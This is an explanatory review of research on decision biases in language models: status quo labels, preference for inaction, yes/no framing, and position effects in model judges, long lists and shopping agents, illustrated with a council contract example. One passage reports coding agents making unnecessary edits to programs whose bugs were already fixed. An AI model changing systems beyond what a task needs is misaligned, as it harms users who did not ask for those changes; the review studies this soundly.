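Pilli and Nallur then gave models each participant's age, sex, country and other details, along with the conversation up to the question. They tried three instructions. The most basic told the model only that it was a participant in a research study, the next asked it to answer naturally as a human, and the last told it to be highly susceptible to biases, including status quo bias.

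The results below are for people who had a simple conversation before the question, and for GPT-4.1 when it simulated them. Cohen's h compares how often people choose an option when it is labeled the status quo and when it is not. It is zero if the label makes no difference, about 0.8 for an effect researchers usually call large, and 3.14 if everybody follows the label.

| Question | People | GPT-4.1, basic instruction | GPT-4.1, told to be biased |
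|---|---|---|---|
| Highway budget | 0.78 | 1.50 | 2.78 |
| Investment | 0.08 | 0.15 | 2.77 |
| College job | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.19 |

With the basic instruction, GPT-4.1 showed a significant bias on the same questions as people and none on the investment question. Pilli and Nallur call this precise, but their measure of precision counts only whether a bias appears on the right questions. GPT-4.1 greatly exaggerated the bias on college jobs, where nearly every simulated professor chose to stay in their current job. Its effect of 2.78 was also far above the 1.26 they report for the original experiment, so it was not simply repeating the published figures.

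The last column shows how strongly an instruction can change the result. When told to be biased, GPT-4.1 followed the label on the investment question almost every time, although people did not. Users asking for advice would rarely write such an instruction, but a milder one, such as a request to answer as a typical council member would, could also introduce biases they did not ask for.

GPT-5 was an exception to the study's overall claim that models reproduced human biases. The study asked three questions, each after either a simple or a demanding conversation, and people were biased in four of the six cases. With the basic instruction, GPT-5 reproduced the bias in none of those four. It did better when told to answer naturally as a human, but only half of the biases it showed matched those of people. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*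 (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), a companion study with 1,648 people and six decision problems, likewise found that the GPT-4 family matched human behavior better than GPT-5 and several open models did. GPT-5's weaker match makes it less suitable for simulating people, though it may also make it a better adviser.

### Does the bias disappear when nobody asks for an imitation?

In a further test, Pilli and Nallur removed the participant's details, the conversation and the instruction to take part in a study, leaving only the question. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, still gave biased answers, so the bias evidently does not require an explicit request to imitate someone. Pilli and Nallur conclude that it is a stable feature of the models.

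However, their test does not show how these models would behave as advisers. The college question begins, "You are currently an assistant professor at College A", so even without any other instruction, the model answers as the person who would have to live with the decision. The questions also remain close to the famous originals, so memorization could still play a part.

In the college question, there may also be good reasons to stay. The two colleges are on opposite coasts of the United States, so a real professor would have to pay for the move and leave friends and colleagues behind. The investment question rules out comparable drawbacks to switching. With the basic instruction, GPT-4.1 showed a huge effect on the college question and almost none on the investment question. This would make sense if the model considered the unstated drawbacks of switching, but the questions differ in too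 many other ways to prove that it did.

The order of the options could also explain the college result. In both versions with a status quo, the option to remain came first, as it had for the students in the 1980s, so a model that preferred the first option would appear to favor the status quo. Order did not determine the answers to the investment question, where GPT-4.1 kept choosing the less risky company even when it came second. But attributing the whole college result to the word "currently" would require testing a version in which the option to move comes first.

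Position is less of a concern in the budget experiment. Horton and colleagues quote the options from one version, in which the present budget came second. If the other versions listed the budgets in the same order, the position of the status quo changed as each budget was given that role, so a preference for the first option could not have produced the general result.

An experiment with the catering bids could compare imitation and advice by asking the model to decide between the same two bids as a member of the council, to predict which one the council will accept, and to recommend the better one. The experimenter would then move the label "current supplier" to the other bid and repeat the questions. If councils usually renew contracts, the model's prediction should change with the label, but its recommendation should change only as far as switching costs and other relevant facts justify.

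### Newer models and better questions

Most models in these experiments are old. The management tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and the newest model in the budget experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in early 2025. In the budget experiment, the newer model from each company had a smaller label bonus than its predecessor. The bonus was 0.316 for GPT-4o and 0.931 for GPT-4, and 0.703 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.911 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5's weaker imitation of people fits this pattern.

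Three comparisons are too few to establish a trend. A label bonus also shrinks if a model's answers become more random, even when its underlying preference stays the same. A smaller bonus would not be progress if the model instead favored change without justification, as GPT-4o did in the management tests.

*A Study of Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Goel, 2026) tested an older model, GPT-4o mini, for five biases, including status quo bias, in hiring, consumer choices and opinion polling, and reports significant susceptibility. The same model scored −0.31 in the management tests. A model's name alone is therefore a poor basis for predicting how the word "current" will affect its answer.

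Another approach is to ask questions that have a correct answer. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) uses decisions with three options that differ in how biased they are, and counts a model as showing status quo bias if it doesn't switch when switching has a positive expected value. This test shows that staying was a mistake, whereas the swap test shows only that a label affected the answer. However, the definition also includes treating inaction as the default, so it mixes status quo bias with omission bias.

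The two approaches would work well together. Suppose the challenger would save the city $5,000 after all switching costs, with no difference in quality or risk. A tester could move the label "current supplier" between the firms, adjusting the prices so that the other firm always offers the same net saving, and then repeat the test with savings of $500 and $50,000. A model that stays with the incumbent at $500 but switches at $5,000 has a bias that costs the city little. A model that still stays at $50,000 should not be advising on the contract. A model that recommends switching when the challenger would cost the city $5,000 more has the opposite bias, which the test can also measure in dollars.

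## Do models favor doing nothing over acting?

In moral dilemmas, most tested models favor inaction, some strongly, and a few favor action. There is less evidence on ordinary decisions, and some of it shows models acting when they should have left things alone. A preference for inaction would help the city's incumbent caterer even if the word "current" had no effect on the model.

### The injured deer

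*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduced OMIT, a benchmark of paired stories that differ in what happens if nobody acts. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for an instruction, and the question is whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend. The model gets each version in a separate conversation and must answer "yes" or "no".

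Answering "no" means doing nothing in both versions, but the outcomes are opposite:

| Friend waits | Friend is about to act | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Suffers in the first version, dies quickly in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies quickly in the first version, suffers in the second | Action bias |
| Yes | No | Dies quickly in both | Consistent |
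| No | Yes | Suffers in both | Consistent |

The omission bias rate is the share of pairs in which the model answers "no" twice, and the action bias rate is the share in which it answers "yes" twice. The consistent rate is the share with one "yes" and one "no", so the three rates add up to 100%. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would score 25% for omission bias, 25% for action bias and 50% for consistency. An omission bias rate is therefore hard to interpret without the action bias rate for comparison.

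The design also separates omission bias from a preference for the present state. The deer is alive in both versions, so a model that always preserved the present state would answer "no" and then "yes", which counts as consistent.

### Models compared with people

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) had already compared models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They asked the models either to advise someone or to answer as a person would. The four main models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*.

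In their first study, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 dilemmas to the models and to 285 people from a representative US sample. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide or report wrongdoing at work. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water at home during a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than the participants did. The researchers found the same in a second study with 474 people and in a third with 491, which used everyday problems from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

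404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports the size of the effect for questions about helping others. In one, a person has to decide whether to keep a job that they hate but that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it didn't.

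These two figures let us estimate the inaction bonus. Under the scoring rule for the two caterers, a 50% share means the altruistic option has no lead, and a 99.25% share means it leads by about 4.9. Half the difference between these leads, about 2.4, is the bonus for inaction. That bonus alone would turn an even choice into a 92% chance of doing nothing. The altruistic option must have had a bonus of about the same size, because the two canceled out when altruism required action. The estimate is rough because it pools four models and because the lead is hard to estimate precisely when the share is so close to 100%.

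People do show omission bias in other settings. *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) replicated a classic 1991 demonstration of it with 313 participants. The bias isn't always a mistake. Many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone who believes this could refuse both to order the deer's death and to interfere with the friend. But that belief probably doesn't explain everything the models did, because Dolan reports that they preferred inaction whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

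### The pull toward "no"

Cheung and colleagues also found that most of the models, unlike people, leaned toward answering "no" whatever the question was. Suppose someone is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call and not help, even though the situation is the same. According to 404 Media, changing the wording shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and those of the four models by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. GPT-4o did not lean toward "no", according to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*.

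This second tendency complicates the deer test, where "no" always means inaction. Separating the two takes four questions:

| | Question about acting | Question about not acting |
|---|---|---|
| Friend waits | Will you have your friend kill the deer? | Will you leave your friend waiting? |
| Friend is about to act | Will you stop your friend? | Will you let your friend go ahead? |

A model that always prefers inaction answers "no" to both questions about acting and "yes" to both questions about not acting. A model that always answers "no" gives the same answers to the questions about acting, so only the questions about not acting can distinguish the two. OMIT includes only questions about acting, so its omission bias rate may partly reflect a tendency to answer "no", and its action bias rate a tendency to answer "yes".

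The strength of this bias varies widely between models. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, collected 1.35 million answers to 20 moral dilemmas from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, some at several levels of reasoning. For the basic comparison, Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. A score of −1 means the model always answered "no", and +1 means it always answered "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with reasoning turned off, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.74. By reversing the printed order of the two answers, Huang divided Sonnet's score into −0.70 for the word "no" itself and −0.21 for its place at the end of the list.

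GPT-5.6 Luna did not seem to have this problem, and its score of −0.08 may be due to chance. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, Luna tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, by 0.42 on the same scale. Claude Sonnet 5 did so by 0.26 to 0.32. An aversion to the word "yes" may have hidden this tendency in the first test. If an official asked such a model whether to renew the contract, and later whether to end it, the model could recommend both.

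Huang also had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, to measure their views without relying on yes/no answers. The effect was largest in dilemmas where the ratings were nearly tied and vanished where they clearly favored one side. With reasoning turned on, Sonnet 4.5's score moved 0.70 closer to zero. When models could state a decision in their own words, they chose one course in 97.5% of their answers, and these decisions agreed well with the ratings. So an official can avoid much of the problem by asking which bid to accept instead of asking a yes/no question. Changing the question doesn't remove a preference for inaction itself, which Huang's experiment did not measure because the stories never varied what would happen by default.

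A related pattern appears when models judge statements. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models whether they agreed that the people in a dilemma "should" do something, and whether they agreed that they "should not" do it. Four small models disagreed with the "should" statements 76% of the time and with the "should not" statements 77% of the time. A model could consistently reject both if it considered the action permissible but not required, but only one of the 198 answers that human readers classified took that position. The same readers found that forcing a choice between "agree" and "disagree" exaggerates how often models truly reverse themselves.

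### How common is omission bias?

OMIT covers more models than Cheung and colleagues did. The table shows the eight in its main experiment and five from a supplementary one, with rounded percentages:

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
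| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 72% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22% | 2% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

Ten of the 13 models showed omission bias more often than action bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had one of the lowest omission bias rates, but its answers favored action regardless of the outcome in nearly a quarter of the pairs.

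These rates overstate how often the bias would appear in a typical dilemma, because Lee and colleagues picked stories likely to bring it out. They began with 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an older collection and had GPT-5 rewrite them as pairs. A smaller model then answered all 657 usable pairs five times, each time following a different moral philosophy, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. The researchers kept the 218 pairs in which at least two philosophies consistently led the model to opposite outcomes. The eight main models had a mean omission bias rate of 0.30 on these pairs and 0.17 on a random sample of all 657. For the five supplementary models, the means were 0.17 and 0.08. Even the random sample came from dilemmas chosen for their ambiguity, so the rates for easier decisions are probably lower still.

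Lee and colleagues compared two model sizes in each of three families, and the larger model had the lower omission bias rate in all three. In the Llama family, the rate fell from 49% to 11%. Some of this drop could come from greater consistency, so it helps to subtract the action bias rate. The remaining lean toward inaction fell from 44 to 6 percentage points for Llama and from 54 to 25 for Gemma, but only from 19 to 15 for Qwen. Three pairs of models can't establish a general rule, and the larger versions may differ in their training as well as their size.

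Claude Sonnet 4.5's results are some evidence that OMIT does not mostly measure the pull toward "no". Sonnet had the strongest pull in Huang's experiment but answered "no" to both questions in only 18% of OMIT's pairs, far less than expected if the pull worked the same way in both tests. The pull may depend on being asked about approval and opposition, or Sonnet's judgments may have been firmer on OMIT's stories. Still, nearly all of its inconsistent answers in OMIT were "no" to both questions, so they reflect some mixture of the pull toward "no" and a preference for inaction.

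The evidence on GPT-4o is mixed. Cheung and colleagues included it among the four models they tested, yet in OMIT it chose action twice slightly more often than it chose inaction twice. The two studies used different stories and prompts, and OMIT's main test allows no reasoning before the answer. Reasoning can matter a good deal, since Lee and colleagues found that some prompts asking for it lowered the omission bias rate and others raised the rate.

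A double "no" may not always be an error. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model would let a scheduled operation go ahead but would not arrange the same operation for the same patient if nobody had scheduled it. They treat the medical facts as identical, but in a real hospital the schedule is evidence that a doctor thought the operation worthwhile. Likewise, a friend who knows about injured animals and is ready to act may have judged that the deer can't recover. To keep models from saying "no" out of obedience, the instructions for rewriting the stories ruled out bosses and commanders as the person about to act. They still allowed friends, colleagues and hospital committees. In a stricter version, the operation would be on the schedule because of a clerical error.

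### From moral dilemmas to ordinary plans

Models sometimes endorse acting even when it means killing someone. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. All five models in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) judged it permissible to divert the trolley. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, GPT-4o advised diverting it in 41.5% of 1,000 runs and advised against it in 30.7%, while o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, advised diverting it in 99.2%. These questions didn't reverse which outcome happens by default, so they can't reveal a small preference for inaction, but they show that a large enough benefit can outweigh any such preference. The problem is also so famous that the models may have learned the usual answer.

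Results from moral dilemmas are fragile even within that setting. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' judgments, and concluded that earlier findings about those judgments did not hold up. The subject of the dilemma also seems to matter. In Elkins and Chun's study, answers varied with the wording nearly twice as much in financial and business dilemmas as in medical ones, which is a concern for anyone using models to award contracts. However, the study had only two dilemmas on each subject.

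When giving policy advice, models tended to favor inaction in one study and action in another. Dolan reports that when Cheung and colleagues asked about legalizing a controversial practice that would benefit public health, the models tended to recommend keeping the law as it was. The models in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) mostly advised countries to intervene in international crises. They recommended staying out even less often when the prompt added a milder form of intervention, but this is weak evidence of action bias, because a third option would lower the share of "no intervention" answers from a half to a third even if the models chose at random. Intervening may also have been the better policy in some scenarios.

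In law, *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) found that GPT's decisions differed markedly from people's in conflicts modeled on the trolley problem. This difference doesn't establish that GPT prefers inaction, and only a test that reversed the default could show whether the two are connected.

The clearest evidence of too much action comes from software. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 reports of already-fixed bugs. The right response was to leave the program alone, apart from its tests and documentation. Agents built on five recent models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases, a tendency Gloaguen and colleagues call an action bias.

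The instructions made a large difference. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the program alone in 60.5% of cases when it received only the bug report, and in 36.5% when the prompt told it to edit the program. The figure was 47.5% when the prompt told it to reproduce the bug before addressing it, and 88.5% when the prompt also said it could stop if there was nothing to fix. A bug report is a request for a repair, so an agent that changes something may be doing what it thinks the user wants.

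Another part of the same experiment is evidence against a general preference for acting. The researchers gave the agents 150 programs that contained a faulty repair and so needed more work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left 71% of them unchanged and GPT-5.4 mini left 77%, both higher than their rates for the programs that needed no changes. These tasks were harder, but an agent that simply preferred to act would have changed most of the programs. Gloaguen and colleagues note that the agents were bad at telling working programs from broken ones, which could explain both kinds of mistake.

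The swap test for the school meals contract, which switches the company that wins if the council does not vote, could use the best parts of these designs. Both prompts would explain that an old procurement rule set the default and that nobody had compared the bids. Both would also ask which company should get the contract, so that a bias toward "yes" or "no" could not affect the answer. If a vote took almost no time or money, and the model still recommended the default company in both prompts, it would be favoring inaction rather than judging the bids.

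## Do models favor the option they read first?

Many models favor the option they read first, but others favor the second, and some switch when the task or the layout of the prompt changes. Putting the current supplier's bid first could therefore help that supplier with one model and hurt it with another. The effect can be very large when two options are about equally good, and it shrinks when one is clearly better.

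### Early tests

In 2024, several widely used models tended to pick the first option when choosing between products. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested whether models favor text that other models wrote. They showed a model two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked it which to choose. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that ignored order would pick the first description half the time. GPT-4 picked the first description in 59 of 79 valid answers (75%), and Llama-3-70b did so in 83% of 880.

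The preference for the first option was weaker, and sometimes reversed, when the models chose between two paper abstracts for a literature review. GPT-4 picked the first abstract 56% of the time. Llama-3-8b, which had picked the first product 63% of the time, picked the first abstract only 17% of the time. These models are long out of date and GPT-4's sample was small, but the direction of the preference also varies by task in newer models.

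### How position can hide a preference

A strong position bias can make a strong preference look weak. Laurito and colleagues give an example, which works as follows. Suppose position alone settles 80% of a model's comparisons, and the model takes the first text in all of them. In the other 20%, it goes by content and picks the model-written text 90% of the time. Since every pair appears in both orders, the model-written text wins half of the comparisons that position settles:

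0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 90% = 40% + 18% = 58%

The preference for model-written text is 90% where position doesn't affect the choice, but a tester who looked only at the total would report a slight preference.

Laurito and colleagues describe this as a model that selects the first item 80% of the time, but such a model would actually select it 90% of the time, because half of its content-based choices also fall on the first text. If a model's total first-option rate is 80%, position settles only 60% of its comparisons, and the same 90% preference shows up as 66%. To recover the hidden preference, a tester needs the share of comparisons that position settles:

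preference = (observed share − ½ × share settled by position) ÷ (1 − share settled by position)

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports a real case in data from a later version of the experiment. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63% of the time, but chose other models' descriptions over human ones about 83% of the time. It picked the same position in both orders for 72% of the products when its own text was in the pair, and for 26% when another model's text was. The formula adjusts the two shares to about 96% and 94%, so the apparent weaker preference for its own text was an effect of position.

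Żatuchin had position records for 27 runs of the experiment, each pairing one model as the chooser with texts from one model. The choosers picked the first option between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the run, and position determined the choice for a median of 40% of the items. The rate can vary even for a single model, as when GPT-3.5 chose between the same kinds of film summaries in two runs on one day and picked the first 11% of the time in one and 49% in the other.

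### Judging summaries in both orders

A model judge is a language model that decides which of two texts is better. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four model judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. At first the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons, so the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. Each judge then compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to name a winner. The article came before the summaries in one layout and after them in the other.

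The verdict flipped in 24% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. A flip can also come from chance, since a judge that tossed a coin would flip on half the pairs. But chance would lead a judge to pick the first summary twice about as often as the second summary twice, so the sign of position bias is an imbalance between the two:

| Judge | Article's place | Picked first summary twice | Picked second summary twice |
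|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 52% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 7% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 11% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 10% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | After | 8% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Before | 19% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | After | 11% | 12% |

Chance could explain most of GPT-OSS-120b's flips when the article came last, but not most of DeepSeek-V3.1's when the article came first. DeepSeek-V3.1's bias also changed direction when the article moved to the end. In seven of the eight rows, the judge more often favored the summary next to the article, so for these judges, a summary's closeness to the article seems to have mattered more than whether it came first or last. If the same happened with contracts, the official could change which bid benefits by moving the city's list of requirements from the top of the prompt to the bottom.

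The verdicts that were stable, meaning they stayed the same after the swap, were mostly consistent with one another, so the judges were not choosing blindly. Zarei and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers summary A to B, B to C and C to A. Among the sets of three summaries with stable verdicts on every pair, at most 1.7% contained a cycle. But few sets met that condition. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave stable verdicts on all three pairs in only 117 of 800 sets.

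In a similar experiment, *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) also put the article before the summaries, but all three of its judges leaned toward the second summary, which was farther from the article. It used 1,000 pairs of news summaries from an older collection and let the judges declare a tie. Order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 pairs. It picked the second summary in both orders in 794 of these, and the first in both orders in one. GPT-4o-mini picked the second in both orders in 273 pairs and the first in 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral, picking the second in both orders in 68 pairs and the first in 38.

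Zhang and colleagues also estimated the size of each bias with a scoring rule much like the one for the two caterers. On the caterers' scale, being listed second added about 4.7 to a summary's score with Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.1 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.2 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Leaving ties aside, the second of two equally good summaries would win about 99%, 76% and 55% of the time. They prove that this estimate requires testing both orders. A tester who uses one order sees only the sum of the quality lead and the position bonus, and so can't distinguish a better summary in a neutral place from an equally good one in a favored place.

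### One model, two directions

Both summary experiments found that GPT-4o-mini favors the second text, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that it favors the first. Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer most of the time on 21 questions (72%), which would be unlikely by chance. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance.

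Differences between the tasks could explain the disagreement. Yagubyan's questions covered writing, coding, mathematics and ethics, and most such questions don't come with a long article to check the answers against. Zarei and colleagues showed that moving the article can reverse a judge's bias, so changing the task could plausibly reverse it too.

The 72% may not measure position at all. Yagubyan randomized the order of the answers across trials, but also describes answer A as the one the judge saw first. If A is a particular answer, it came second in about half the trials, and its wins reflect its content. If A is whichever answer came first, it is hard to explain why GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions. It would have had to pick the same position every time, whichever answer was there. Based on the numbers alone, it seems more likely to me that A is a particular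 answer.

Whichever reading is right, the evidence that GPT-4o-mini favors the second of two summaries is much stronger than the evidence that it favors the first of two answers. The contrast also shows why nobody can look up a model's position bias and subtract it, since the bias depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model. Even small changes to the prompt matter. When Zarei and colleagues allowed DeepSeek-V3.1 to answer "equal", it almost never did, but in prompts that put the article first, the share of its picks that went to the first option rose from 76% to 85%. An official who wants to know whether order affected a recommendation has to swap the order of the actual bids and run the comparison again.

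### Why close options suffer most

The scoring rule for the two caterers explains why order matters most when the options are close. Suppose first place is worth 0.4, as in the earlier example, and caterer A's bid has a quality lead over caterer B's:

| A's quality lead | Chance of picking A when A is first | Chance of picking A when A is second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
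| 5 | 99.5% | 99.0% |

The position bonus is the same in every row, but it moves the result by 20 percentage points when the bids are equal and by only half a point when A is far better. The flip rate therefore depends on how many closely matched pairs a test contains, so DeepSeek-V3.1's 53% rate does not predict how often it would flip when the bids are very different.

Shopping experiments show that a model can easily miss a small difference. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones. When the discount was 1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to choose the cheaper product more than 63% of the time, and GPT-4o more than 25% of the time. Both did much better when the discount was 10%. The answers in Yagubyan's study were also close in quality. When the judges rated each answer separately, the average gap was 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini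 and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. On one question, GPT-4.1-mini gave its most common verdict in only 44% of trials.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't tell which summary is better. If so, flips should be most common among the most similar pairs. But on a similarity measure where 1 means identical, the pairs that flipped averaged 0.876 and the stable pairs 0.868, a negligible difference. The measure may be a poor guide to closeness in quality, because two summaries can select different facts and still be equally good. All the pairs were also very similar, which left little variation to detect.

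GPT-5-mini's separate verdicts on informativeness and fluency give the explanation some support. In a version that allowed ties and had the judges analyze the summaries first, it reversed itself on 20% of pairs when judging informativeness and on none when judging fluency. It often rated two summaries equally fluent. Position affected its verdict when it chose a winner between summaries with different facts.

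### Do larger models and written reasoning help?

Both seem to help on questions with a right answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, a study from October 2026, used a standard test with four possible answers to each question. They put the right answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D, and measured the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy. The table gives that gap in percentage points, first for direct answers and then for prompts that added "Let's think step by step":

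| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning cut the average gap from 8.0 points to 3.5, but it didn't help GPT-5.2 and slightly widened the gap for DeepSeek-V3.2. The benefit of size is less clear. With reasoning, the gap shrank steadily as Qwen models got larger (their names give the number of parameters in billions). Without reasoning, the largest Qwen model had a bigger gap than every other Qwen model except the smallest.

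Changing the prompt or the language can undo much of the improvement. Adding five sample answers without reasoning to the prompt raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap to 56.9 points, and adding five with reasoning raised GPT-5.2's to 8.1. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even when it reasoned step by step. Li and colleagues conclude that models with a built-in thinking mode, which reason before answering, are nearly immune. For the four-answer test, that conclusion rests on two DeepSeek models, one of which already had almost no gap.

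A large position bonus can also produce only a small gap in accuracy. When a model scores the correct answer far above the other options, it picks that answer wherever it appears. But the official's two bids may be nearly equal, with no right answer to put one far ahead. Zarei and colleagues also had their judges reason step by step, and GPT-OSS-120b, which reasons before every answer, still flipped on about a quarter of the pairs.

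### Long lists

The smaller models that researchers have tested favor early candidates in long lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models between 5 and 160 candidates, only one of them right, and spread the right answers evenly over the list. In one task, models had to pick a patient's diagnosis from 160 candidates. An unbiased model would make about 20% of its picks from each fifth of the list. Llama-3.1-8B made 81% of its picks from the first fifth, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%. They made 1%, 3% and 9% of their picks, respectively, from the last fifth.

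These models favored early candidates mainly because of their place in the list. The first candidate was number 1, so Lin and colleagues tested whether a preference for low numbers explained the result. They reversed the numbering so that the first candidate had the highest number. The models still favored early candidates, and increasingly so as the lists grew.

In another experiment, the same researchers found the wrong candidate that Llama-3.1-8B rated highest in a list of 80, then inserted the right answer at different points. The later the right answer came, the more often the model still chose that wrong candidate. This resembles a contest between an incumbent and a challenger, although nothing in the prompt described the wrong candidate as the current option.

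Stronger models are also less accurate on long lists, but that doesn't prove that they favor the options at the top. On the diagnosis task, GPT-5.4 was right 98.5% of the time with 5 candidates, 77.5% with 160 and 49% with 640. The last result is still far better than random guessing, which would be right less than 0.2% of the time. Lin and colleagues report only the model's accuracy, so its mistakes could have fallen anywhere in the list.

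### Shopping pages

On a web page, the first option isn't always the most favored one. The October 2025 version of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* describes three models that looked at a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and chose one to buy. The researchers shuffled the products and varied their prices, ratings and labels at random, which let them estimate the effect of each position separately. Their estimates imply these chances for eight identical products, where a model without position bias would pick each one 12.5% of the time:

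| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

All three models favored the top row, but only GPT-4.1 strongly favored the top left corner, where an English-speaking reader would start. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the product in that corner slightly less often than it would have by chance. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and a 17% increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

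Position still mattered when the models got a plain text list without images, so the layout of the page was not the only cause. With the text list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favored the first product, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the third. The biases can also change without notice. An earlier preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row, but the official release favored the top. A seller could lose customers because of such an update even if its product and its place on the page stayed the same.

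### When the order follows popularity

If a website shuffles its products for every visitor, a model's bias toward the first option makes individual recommendations worse but helps each product equally often. If the website lists bestsellers first, the same bias helps products that already sell the most.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared listing songs in random order with listing them by popularity. They had 13 models play large groups of listeners with different tastes. Each listener saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups, the listeners also saw how many recommendations each song already had, with the titles in random order. In others, the most recommended songs came first.

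When the songs were listed by popularity instead of in random order, 12 of the 13 models (all but Claude Sonnet 4.6) made recommendations that differed more from the ones they made without seeing any counts. For GPT-4o mini, the correlation between a song's share of recommendations with and without the counts fell from 0.35 with random order to 0.15 with popularity order. For GPT-5, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.82. Position may not explain the whole difference, because the prompt also told the models that the list was in order of popularity, which could have drawn more attention to the counts.

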